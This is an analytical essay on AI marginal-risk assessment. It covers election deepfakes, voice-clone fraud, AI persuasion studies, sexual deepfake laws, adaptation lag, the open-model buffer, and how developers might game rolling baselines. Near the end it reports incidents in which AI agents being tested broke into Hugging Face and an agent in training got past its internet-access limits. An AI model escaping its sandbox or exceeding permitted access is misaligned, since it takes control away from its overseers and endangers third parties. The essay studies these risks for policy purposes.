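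It is difficult to check publicly how much credit screening deserves, because a detailed list of which companies screen well would weaken the deterrent. According to IFP, researchers have kept some test results unpublished for this reason. A developer that cites screening in a risk report may therefore be unable to show readers all the evidence, but a regulator or an independent auditor could examine it privately. Without such a check, it is safer to credit only the coverage and detection rates that someone outside the industry has tested.

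## Do habits, norms and laws keep pace with AI deception?

Testing whether people have become better at resisting AI deception is much harder than testing DNA screening software, which researchers can do by sending the software dangerous sequences and counting how many it catches. People's defences against deception include suspicion, office routines, social disapproval and laws, and nobody records who has them. An assessor usually has to infer how strong these defences are from the harm that still occurs, but that harm also depends on how often someone tries to deceive.

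### Election deepfakes in 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. That month, a political consultant had a New Orleans street magician make a robocall that faked President Biden's voice. The audio took 20 minutes to make and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* later examined the cases of AI use that *WIRED* had collected from that year's elections around the world. The researchers, who had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, estimated what each item would have cost to make without AI. Schneier reports in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that they found half the uses weren't deceptive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

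The evidence suggests that AI was adding to a plentiful supply of misleading material for an audience that didn't want much more of it. There is less support for the explanation that society had adapted, so that deepfakes failed or people were afraid to make them. Anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph for free, so cost was hardly an obstacle before AI lowered it. Schneier argues that people share political material as a form of social signalling, and showing which side you are on doesn't require a convincing fake. He also told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the major false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign, about pet-eating and hurricane relief.

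If weak demand is the main explanation, election deepfakes are weak evidence that pre-AI baselines are obsolete. In the phishing example, the estimate that assumed unchanged defences was too high because the companies had bought security keys. But the people who predicted disaster in 2024 seem to have overestimated what AI would add even against the old defences, so accounting for newer defences would not have corrected their mistake.

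Adaptation may still have played a part. The consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that the robocall wasn't repeated. But laws against election interference predate chatbots, so a pre-AI baseline already includes much of this deterrent. Bernardi and colleagues suggest newer measures, such as checking that social media accounts belong to humans and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election. An assessor can count these measures only where they are in place.

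*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, November 2025) reported a similar pattern in a separate database, where deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political ones, even during election periods. But both collections consist of known cases, so they would miss fakes that nobody recognised and private conversations between voters and chatbots. Deepfakes can also do harm without fooling anyone. Schiff, one of Wack's co-authors, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had helped to stir up hostility between parties. The cases from 2024 are also weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

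### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Fraud leaves better records than political deception because victims can report how much money they lost. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes 22,364 of these complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses.

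Most of that money went to investment scams. Victims lost $632 million to investment scams that the FBI could link to AI, out of $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Businesses lost over $30 million to payment fraud that used AI-written emails or cloned voices. Distress scams, in which a criminal uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, cost victims more than $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*.

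The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low, since victims who don't recognise a fake won't report it as one. iTnews takes the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion as a sign that most victims can't recognise AI's role, but many of those scams may not have used AI. The figures could also overstate AI's effect, because some of the criminals who used it would have succeeded without it. If fakes become more convincing, fewer victims will mention AI, so the official count could fall while the harm grows.

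Comparing total losses with those of an earlier year also doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release that November, and then doubled again by 2025. The AI-related losses reported in 2025 equal about 8% of the increase since 2022. Attributing the whole increase to AI would probably greatly overstate its role, but counting only confirmed cases would miss every fake that nobody detected.

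Telling people to look and listen more carefully probably won't solve the problem. Bernardi and colleagues already noted in 2024, citing a study by Cooke and co-authors, that people often struggle to tell synthetic media from real media. In its report, the FBI describes such content as increasingly difficult to detect, according to iTnews.

Some defences work even if nobody can spot the fake. If a company requires staff to confirm every large payment by ringing a number already on file, a perfect imitation of the chief executive's voice would fail for the same reason as a crude forged email. Companies had good reason to adopt this rule before voice cloning, and they still lose about $3 billion a year to payment fraud of this kind, nearly all of it with no confirmed link to AI. It isn't possible to tell from the FBI's figures how many companies now follow the rule, because people report successful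 frauds far more reliably than those stopped by a phone call.

Official responses are small compared with the losses. The FBI says Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024, but Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025 alone. In September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was still asking for comments on whether to update its rule against impersonation scams (Newsroom America, 2026).

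### Familiarity and persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest reason to doubt that people will become harder to influence as they get used to chatbots. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

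The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Ordinary people moved opinion 4.7 points more than the control, which was 8.2 points less than the AI models.

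The size of the AI models' effect also depended on the baseline. It was about 13 points compared with no persuasion, 8 compared with an ordinary person, and less than 5 compared with a champion debater. A campaign that already employs excellent persuaders therefore gains less from AI per conversation, though AI lets it hold many more conversations.

The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05), and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion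 as true ones.

None of the experiments directly tested the effect of familiarity with AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, yet AI persuasion still works. They also cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing about the topic may help people resist a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

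Participants who talked to an AI also donated more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

The AI's influence decreased more with time than with awareness. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is good news about single conversations, but repeated ones might have a more lasting effect, and a campaign could contact voters the day before an election. The participants had volunteered for the study and typically talked for 14 minutes, which few strangers online would do.

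### Sexual images made without consent

The harm from sexual deepfakes and the delay in responding to it are easier to see. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the tools' popularisation to 2017. By 2023, as Bernardi and colleagues note, investigators had documented people using open-weight models to make sexual images of real people and of children. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, had been downloaded 483 million times by April 2026, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The same article cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children depicted in sexual deepfakes in 2025.

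In early January 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Euronews (2026). X introduced restrictions after a public backlash and a European investigation. Those restrictions are safeguards on one company's model, and they don't protect anyone from images made with other apps.

The United States responded with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request or face a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The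 criminal penalties count as adaptation through avoidance, and the removals as adaptation through remedy.

The removal process starts only when a victim, or someone acting for them, finds the image and makes a written request. According to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the request must include a signature, enough information to locate the image, contact details and a statement that the victim did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. At Grok's January rate, one chatbot could make over 320,000 images in that time, although not all of them would fall under the Act.

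Small changes to an image can also make the process fail. Thakker (2026) explains in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry* that platforms find copies by comparing digital fingerprints, which change when someone alters the image, so a victim may need a separate request for each version. Some matching software tolerates small changes, but the legal duty covers only identical copies. Thakker also expects platforms to remove too much. After an earlier American law made websites liable for promoting prostitution, several sites banned sex workers, who lost income and safer ways to find clients. An assessor who counted only the harmful images removed would miss these losses.

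The first signs of enforcement came quickly. Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by the day after the duties began. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

The European Union targeted the AI tools used to make such images. Its negotiators agreed on a ban in May 2026, and it has applied since 2 December. Companies may not sell AI systems designed to make these images, or systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent their creation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Deliberately using AI to make them is also illegal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual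 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

Most of the ban restricts which AI tools people can get and what safeguards those tools have, so it is not adaptation in the strict sense. In the function R(capability, defences), these restrictions lower capability. An assessor who has already assumed that fewer people can use nudify apps should not also count the ban as an improved defence.

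On the day the EU's deepfake ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites there were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made temporary appointments. One day is too soon to judge the law, but these gaps show that an assessor shouldn't assume the ban was fully effective from its start date.

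We can't yet tell from the available numbers whether any of these laws has reduced the harm. The download count is cumulative, so it can only rise, and the UNICEF figure covers the year before platforms had to act. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that plausible defences against this misuse would be hard to put in place, and the slow response gives little reason to doubt that. The American removal duty began nearly two and a half years after the end of 2023, and the EU ban began just under three years after.

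### Protective norms and mere habituation

Laws work better when people also disapprove of what the laws forbid. Masnick (2026) thinks Minnesota's ban on nudify tools is badly drafted and probably unconstitutional, but he still wants people to shun those who use the tools. He writes that norms take time to form and that the shunning is "still catching up to the technology".

A norm of this kind reduces harm if it leads fewer people to make the images, or leads recipients to delete and report them. But people can also get used to the images, and complaint figures alone may not show which has happened. Suppose pupils at a group of schools make 100 fake nudes a month and victims report 60. If disapproval cuts the number made to 50 and victims report the same share, reports fall to 30. Reports might also fall to 30 if pupils still make 100 but come to see them as normal, and victims stop expecting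 help. Pupils would be safer only in the first case.

To tell the two apart, researchers could survey pupils anonymously about whether they have made or received fake nudes, or been harmed by them. As people become familiar with fake nudes, the images might damage victims' reputations less, because everyone would assume they are fake. But they would still humiliate and frighten many victims, so an assessor should measure those harms directly instead of treating a decline in public outrage as adaptation.

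### The liar's dividend

Widespread suspicion also helps liars, because once people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a genuine one can more easily claim that it is fake. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend.

Suppose 100 damaging recordings of politicians appear in a year, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are fake. If voters believe all of them, they are wrong about 20. If warnings about deepfakes lead voters to reject 15 of the fakes and 24 of the genuine recordings, they believe only five fakes but are wrong about 29 recordings in total. An assessor who counted only the fakes that voters believed would miss this increase in errors and judge the warnings a success.

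Genuine recordings can look fake. In 2024, a video circulated in Britain of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of migration. Her words didn't seem to match her mouth and the BBC logo appeared to move, but the video was real, as Verdict explains. It dated from 2015, and people were presenting it as recent. The case shows why visual flaws are a poor test, though it isn't an example of the liar's dividend. Even a perfect deepfake detector would have missed the deception, because the footage was genuine.

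Like the price of the security keys, the liar's dividend is a drawback of adapting to AI, and a rolling baseline would leave it out once distrust had become normal. Defences that check a specific claim largely avoid the liar's dividend. An employee who rings the chief executive back can reject a false request and still act on a real one, whereas an employee who has only learned to distrust voices may ignore both. Researchers who test whether people have adapted therefore need to show them genuine recordings as well as fakes, because someone who believed nothing would get a perfect score on a test made up only of fakes.

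## What happens to the argument when adaptation comes late?

Laws against sexual deepfakes took years to arrive. An assessor who counts a defence before people have it can understate risk by treating them as protected when they are not, though ignoring adaptation can also overstate risk. The size of the error depends largely on how long a defence takes to arrive compared with the time between model releases.

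### How long people go without a defence

Suppose developers release a significantly more capable model every T months, and people need L months (the adaptation lag) after each release to put a defence in place. If L is shorter than T, people face the newest capability without a defence for a fraction L/T of the time. For example, if each release comes in January and the defence follows in July, people are without a defence for half of each year.

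If the adaptation lag L is at least as long as the time T between releases, the defences in place were always built for an earlier model. With a release every four months and a lag of six months, the defence against January's model arrives in July, two months after May's model came out.

In the phishing example, the companies lost money at a rate of $6.0m a year before they had security keys and $1.5m a year afterwards. Suppose every release pushes the rate back up to $6.0m, and every new defence brings it down to $1.5m again. As long as L is no longer than T, the average yearly harm is:

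*average harm = $1.5m + (L/T) × $4.5m*

With one release a year, this gives:

| Adaptation lag | Share of the year without a defence | Harm over the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1.5m |
| 3 months | 25% | $2.625m |
| 6 months | 50% | $3.75m |
| 12 months | 100% | $6.0m |

An assessor who reads the baseline only after people have adapted reports $1.5m in every row. With a six-month lag, that is 40% of what the companies lose. The assessor understates the marginal risk by an even larger proportion. Phishing cost these companies $1.0m a year before AI, so their losses have risen by $2.75m, but the assessor would report a rise of $0.5m.

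The frozen-defence estimate is also wrong. With a six-month lag, its $6.0m is $2.25m too high, and the $1.5m estimate that assumes the new defences is too low by the same amount. The estimate that assumes the new defences is closer if the lag is less than half the time between releases, and the frozen-defence estimate is closer if the lag is longer than that. An assessor therefore needs to know when a defence will arrive as well as how well it works.

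A developer with a rolling baseline can easily make this mistake. It measures harm just before a new release, when defenders have had the longest time to respond to the previous model and harm is at its lowest point in the cycle. If it assumes that the same defences will hold against the new model, it leaves out the months in which they won't.

Faster releases have the same effect as slower defences. If developers released a model every six months instead of every twelve, a three-month lag would leave the companies undefended half the time, and their losses would rise from $2.625m to $3.75m a year. Real intervals can be even shorter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out 84 days apart, according to figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But not every release brings a significant new danger, so T for a particular kind of harm may be much longer.

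The formula also assumes that everyone gets the defence on the same day. If protection instead spread evenly over the first six months, the harm would be the same as with a three-month lag. And it assumes that criminals can use the new model as soon as it exists, though many have to wait.

### The adaptation buffer

Developers usually keep the weights of their most capable models private, which lets them watch for misuse and ban users. Attackers can escape that supervision once someone publishes an equally capable open model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time open models take to catch up an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

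The idea goes back to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which describes a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Pilz and colleagues explain that this period exists because the cost of training a model to a given standard falls over time, as hardware gets cheaper and better algorithms need less computing power. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

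As costs fall, more people can afford to train a model with a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. The companies that spend most therefore tend to discover each new capability first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

This makes it hard to permanently keep a particular capability from people who would misuse it. Toner compares AI with an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that real nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner concludes that trying to block access to dangerous AI indefinitely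 would be ineffective and oppressive, but that delaying access is worthwhile.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait longer before publishing open equivalents of the best models, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. With an early forecast, the buffer can begin before any model has the capability. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. She considered this forecast clear enough to start preparing.

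In the lag model, if defenders start work when a capability appears at the frontier and need D months, and the buffer lasts B months, the lag is D − B. If a defence takes ten months, a four-month buffer leaves a lag of six months and a seven-month buffer leaves a lag of three. With annual releases, the longer buffer would save the companies $1.125m a year, as would a forecast that let defenders start three months earlier.

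Attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments, competitors or major terrorist groups might steal the weights of a private one. Toner adds that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. Attackers would already have those models, so there would be no buffer.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Both estimates use an index that combines many tests.

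For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test data. If Epoch AI had required the open model's main score to be higher, the average gap would have been six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. If a company lets defenders use a model it is withholding from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they can start preparing before any public release.

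For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the longer attacks because it had fewer of them.

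AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but cautions that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later evidence on hacking is mixed. In joint British and American tests reported by The Decoder, Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index to place GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind.

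Raschka found a much shorter gap in general ability for the strongest open model of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, but only because a month had passed. The 64-day figure is the better measure of the buffer because it is how long attackers had to wait. Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Attackers can use the best open model available, so the fastest open developer determines how long the buffer lasts, and an average over several developers would overstate it.

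The buffer could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and American companies are making it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs.

A buffer of four to seven months is longer than the 60 to 90 days most sectors take to patch a flaw, so they can patch it in time if someone finds it early enough. Healthcare organisations take 491 days, so they would remain vulnerable for nine to twelve months after the buffer ends. Repairing DNA screening software took up to three years, and passing laws against sexual deepfakes took about as long, so neither would be finished within any buffer researchers have measured.

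The response to Mythos Preview is a rough test of how well defenders use a buffer. If open models needed seven months to match it, attackers would have gained its abilities in November 2026, when open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### Harms that people can't undo

Averaging harm over a year makes sense for phishing because a company that loses money in March can still benefit from a defence in September. It doesn't work for permanent harms such as death, because safer months later in the cycle can't help people who have already died.

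Suppose a deadly engineered outbreak has a 2% chance per year while people lack a defence against the newest models, and a 0.1% chance per year once they have one. If a new model comes out every year and the defence arrives six months later, the chance in any year is about 1.05%, and the chance of at least one outbreak in ten years is about 10%. An assessor who always measured after the defence arrived would leave out the months that carry about 95% of the risk, and would put the ten-year figure at 1%.

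The historical record may not reveal the mistake. With a 1.05% chance of an outbreak each year, ten years will probably pass without one, and the assessor's low estimate will seem right.

Some damage is permanent because one problem leads to others that are harder to solve. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of AI disrupting the labour market. Governments might be able to help workers adapt to the early stages of automation. But if they act too late, mass dissatisfaction and economic hardship could destabilise society, which would be much harder to fix. Although Bernardi and colleagues wrote their paper to promote adaptation, they warn that AI may create problems faster than society is equipped to solve them.

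Societies have often adapted by learning from accidents. Complaints about car safety peaked in 1965, according to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, and road deaths began to fall about five years later. Engineers and legislators could learn from earlier crashes because no single crash destroyed their ability to respond. To learn this way, people need accidents that are serious enough to attract attention but small enough to survive. Survivors could also learn from a catastrophe that killed millions of people, but their adaptation would come too late to help those who died.

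OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that even people who survive an incident and learn from it may not prevent the next one. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some training. In September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models. The second incident seems to have done less damage, so the corrections may have helped, but they didn't prevent it.

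OpenAI's corrections were safeguards rather than adaptation, but the incidents are still relevant. Both happened during testing or training, so delaying the models' public release would not have prevented either one. Toner similarly does not expect the adaptation buffer to work well against loss of control. People have no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves, although they have long dealt with criminals using new tools.

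### Shortening the lag

Staged release shortens the lag in adaptation. If hospitals and software companies get a model three months before attackers do, they can start adapting three months earlier. Bernardi and colleagues add that limited access gives a company time to watch how people use its model. Staged release works as long as the company keeps control of the model and nobody else releases an equivalent. Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but the weights leaked online within a week.

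Publishing a model's weights on purpose permanently ends its staged release. Developers of open models can still give notice by announcing a model before they publish it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on research by the analyst firm RedMonk, says the delay between announcement and publication has generally grown, reaching 96 days for Llama 3.1. But the reasons for the delay are increasingly commercial, so developers might drop it when it stops being profitable.

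Some preparation can begin before a threat exists. Cryptographers have designed new encryption standards to withstand quantum computers, though Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes the danger from such computers as purely theoretical so far. The new standards became useful sooner than expected. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

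OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies urged everyone else to do the same, according to The Times of Israel's *'Do not underestimate': Tech giants issue urgent encryption warning* (2026). They kept the details of the discoveries private, which gives defenders a buffer. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet security company, called the move urgent, but Knodel thinks there is plenty of time. She bases this mainly on a different finding, which Anthropic showed to cryptographers privately in November and then published. That finding concerned the mathematics behind the new standards, and the cryptographers who reviewed it found no practical way to break the standards.

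The encryption case is probably about as favourable to defenders as real cases get, because they had a replacement ready before the problem appeared. Even so, many organisations had not installed it. Switching also protects only future messages. Anyone who has copied a message that uses the old encryption can read it later if that encryption fails.

Slow diffusion gives people time to prepare for harms that depend on organisations adopting AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe one such harm, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until humans can no longer oversee them. Each institution would have to choose to do this, so regulators could intervene, for instance by requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions. Regulators might have less time than it seems, because institutions that can't check an AI system's work may also start relying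 on AI auditors.

A criminal, by contrast, can download an open model in an evening. Cost is also unlikely to stop criminals. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

AI can also speed up the defence. Because the leading companies have better models than most attackers, Pilz and colleagues suggest using those models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. How well this works depends on the size of the lead, which will be large against an individual with an open model and smaller against a hostile government that trains its own. If AI progress in some field approaches a ceiling, the lead will shrink, though a rich company could still run many more copies of its model than an attacker could.

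Defenders also need models that will help them. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had slowed the defence. Hugging Face switched to an open GLM model, which sped it up. Developers of closed models can avoid this problem by arranging access for trusted defenders in advance, but only for defenders they have thought of.

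Some defences would need permission as well as technology. Pilz and colleagues note that an AI system may need access to sensitive networks to protect them, and that protecting people from AI manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. Governments would have to decide whether to allow such access and monitoring, and that decision could take longer than building the system.

AI is least likely to close the gap in biology. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a much better model could not provide an adequate defence. They recommend controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, neither of which requires defenders to have the better model.

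## Can a rolling baseline be gamed by those who set it?

Late adaptation can mislead an assessor who is trying to be accurate. A developer that sets its own baseline may also want a low risk estimate so it can release a model sooner and spend less on safeguards. Competition adds to this incentive because a company that chooses a strict baseline may lose customers to one that doesn't.

With a rolling baseline, the developer chooses again at every release which model to compare with, which defences to assume and which claims about rivals to believe. Any of these choices can lower the reported risk without making anyone safer.

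### Ways to lower the estimate

A developer can make a new model look less risky by comparing it with the riskiest model already available. Suppose testers put the same 100 dangerous questions to several models, and the new model gives 40 useful answers. The riskiest existing model gives 38, a more popular one gives 25, and the most popular gives 10. The developer could report that its model adds 2, 15 or 30 useful answers, depending on which model it is compared with.

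The right figure depends on what attackers use now. If 10% use the riskiest model, 30% the second and 60% the most popular, they get about 17 useful answers on average, so moving them all to the new model would add about 23. The developer could justify reporting an increase of 2 only if every attacker would otherwise use the riskiest model.

A developer can also take credit for defences that many companies haven't adopted. In the phishing example, if companies that account for half the losses have installed security keys, yearly harm is $3.75m, midway between the $6.0m without keys and the $1.5m with them. A developer that assumes every company has keys, perhaps because an industry guideline recommends them, reports only $1.5m.

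A developer's last release can raise the starting point for its next one. Suppose a company publishes an open model that increases yearly harm from $1.0m to $3.0m. Nobody can recall the weights, so the company's next assessment starts at $3.0m. If the second model raises harm to $3.2m, the company reports an increase of $0.2m. That figure correctly describes the harm that withholding the second model would prevent, but it leaves out the $2.0m that the company's first model added to the starting point. This is why the University of California, Berkeley's *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rules out comparing an open-weight release with the developer's previous one.

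Finally, a developer can leave others to pay for defence. Every security key that a company buys lowers the harm the next model can do, and so lowers the developer's risk estimate without the developer spending anything, whereas the developer has to pay for its own safeguards. A developer that considers only its own costs would therefore rather rely on other people's defences than improve its safeguards.

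### The arithmetic of risk creep

Suppose a company allows itself to release any model that raises total risk by less than 5% compared with the day before. It releases ten models, each of which adds 4%. Every model passes, but the increases compound:

*1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48*

Total risk has risen by 48%. If the company had applied the same 5% limit to a fixed baseline, the second model would have failed, because two 4% increases compound to just over 8%.

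After 18 such releases, total risk has doubled. That could take a single company several years, but six companies releasing three models each would do it in one year. A company can also divide a large step into small ones. A model that added 12% would fail the test, but three models that each added just under 4% would all pass and produce the same rise.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga also worry that under post-AI baselines, each model may appear safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Berkeley recommendations warn about exponential growth because of the same compounding.

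The 48% figure assumes that nobody adapts. If defenders cut total risk by 3% after each release, ten releases raise it by only 9%. If they cut it by 4% each time, it ends up about 2% lower than it started. But the company reports a 4% increase for every model in all three cases, so someone who read all ten reports could not tell whether total risk had risen by half or fallen slightly. The reports are therefore not evidence for or against the view that society is keeping up with AI.

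### Judging a rival's model

A developer that uses a competitor's model as its baseline has to assess a system it didn't build. The competitor clauses in Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's framework rest on the claim that matching a careless rival would add little to total risk. Williams and colleagues break that claim into three steps, which the company has to get right in turn:

1. The rival's model has passed a capability threshold.
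2. The rival's model lacks equivalent protections.
3. Lowering the company's own protections would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find the first step hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it still hadn't determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, a company might have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, use different methods or exaggerate the model's performance. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which could help.

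In the second step, a company can easily underestimate a rival's protections. The rival may keep some secret, and outsiders can't always detect protections from the model's behavior. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own protections.

If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The errors also tend to favour weaker protections, because a company under commercial pressure would like to conclude that it can lower its own safeguards, and it will conclude this if it overrates its rival's capabilities or underrates its rival's safeguards.

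The third step depends on how attackers behave. For total misuse risk to stay the same when two models are equally capable, Williams and colleagues say that at least three conditions would have to hold:

| Condition | Why it might fail | Williams and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's risky model | They may know only the more famous model | Questionable |
| Attackers can easily switch to it | An open model may need expensive hardware or technical skill | Questionable |
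| Attackers gain nothing by using both models | The models may have different strengths | Unlikely to hold |

An example shows why the first condition matters. Suppose 1,000 attackers make one dangerous request each, half to a company's model that blocks 99% of such requests and half to a rival's that blocks 60%. The company's model helps 5 attackers and the rival's helps 200, or 205 in total. If the company lowers its protection to 61%, its model helps 195 attackers and the total rises to 395. But if all 1,000 attackers had already known about the rival's model and used it, 400 would have received help regardless of the company's level of protection.

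The same reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, so a second careless company adds victims even if the first company's model is just as bad. Williams and colleagues also point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, a second could double that chance, and escaped models might help each other.

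Even perfect assessments could lead to lower standards. The least careful company would set the baseline, and several others might lower their protections at once to avoid a competitive disadvantage. One company's judgement can also influence another's. Meta considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it, and may therefore accept weaker protections. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta might then lower theirs without weighing those benefits.

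### What OpenAI's clause would prevent

OpenAI's April 2025 clause guards against some of this gaming by requiring confirmation, public notice, stronger safeguards than the rival's and no meaningful increase in overall risk.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but the company in the example could still drop from 99% to 61% and keep that promise. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent that drop, and to apply it OpenAI would need to know whether attackers were already using the rival's model.

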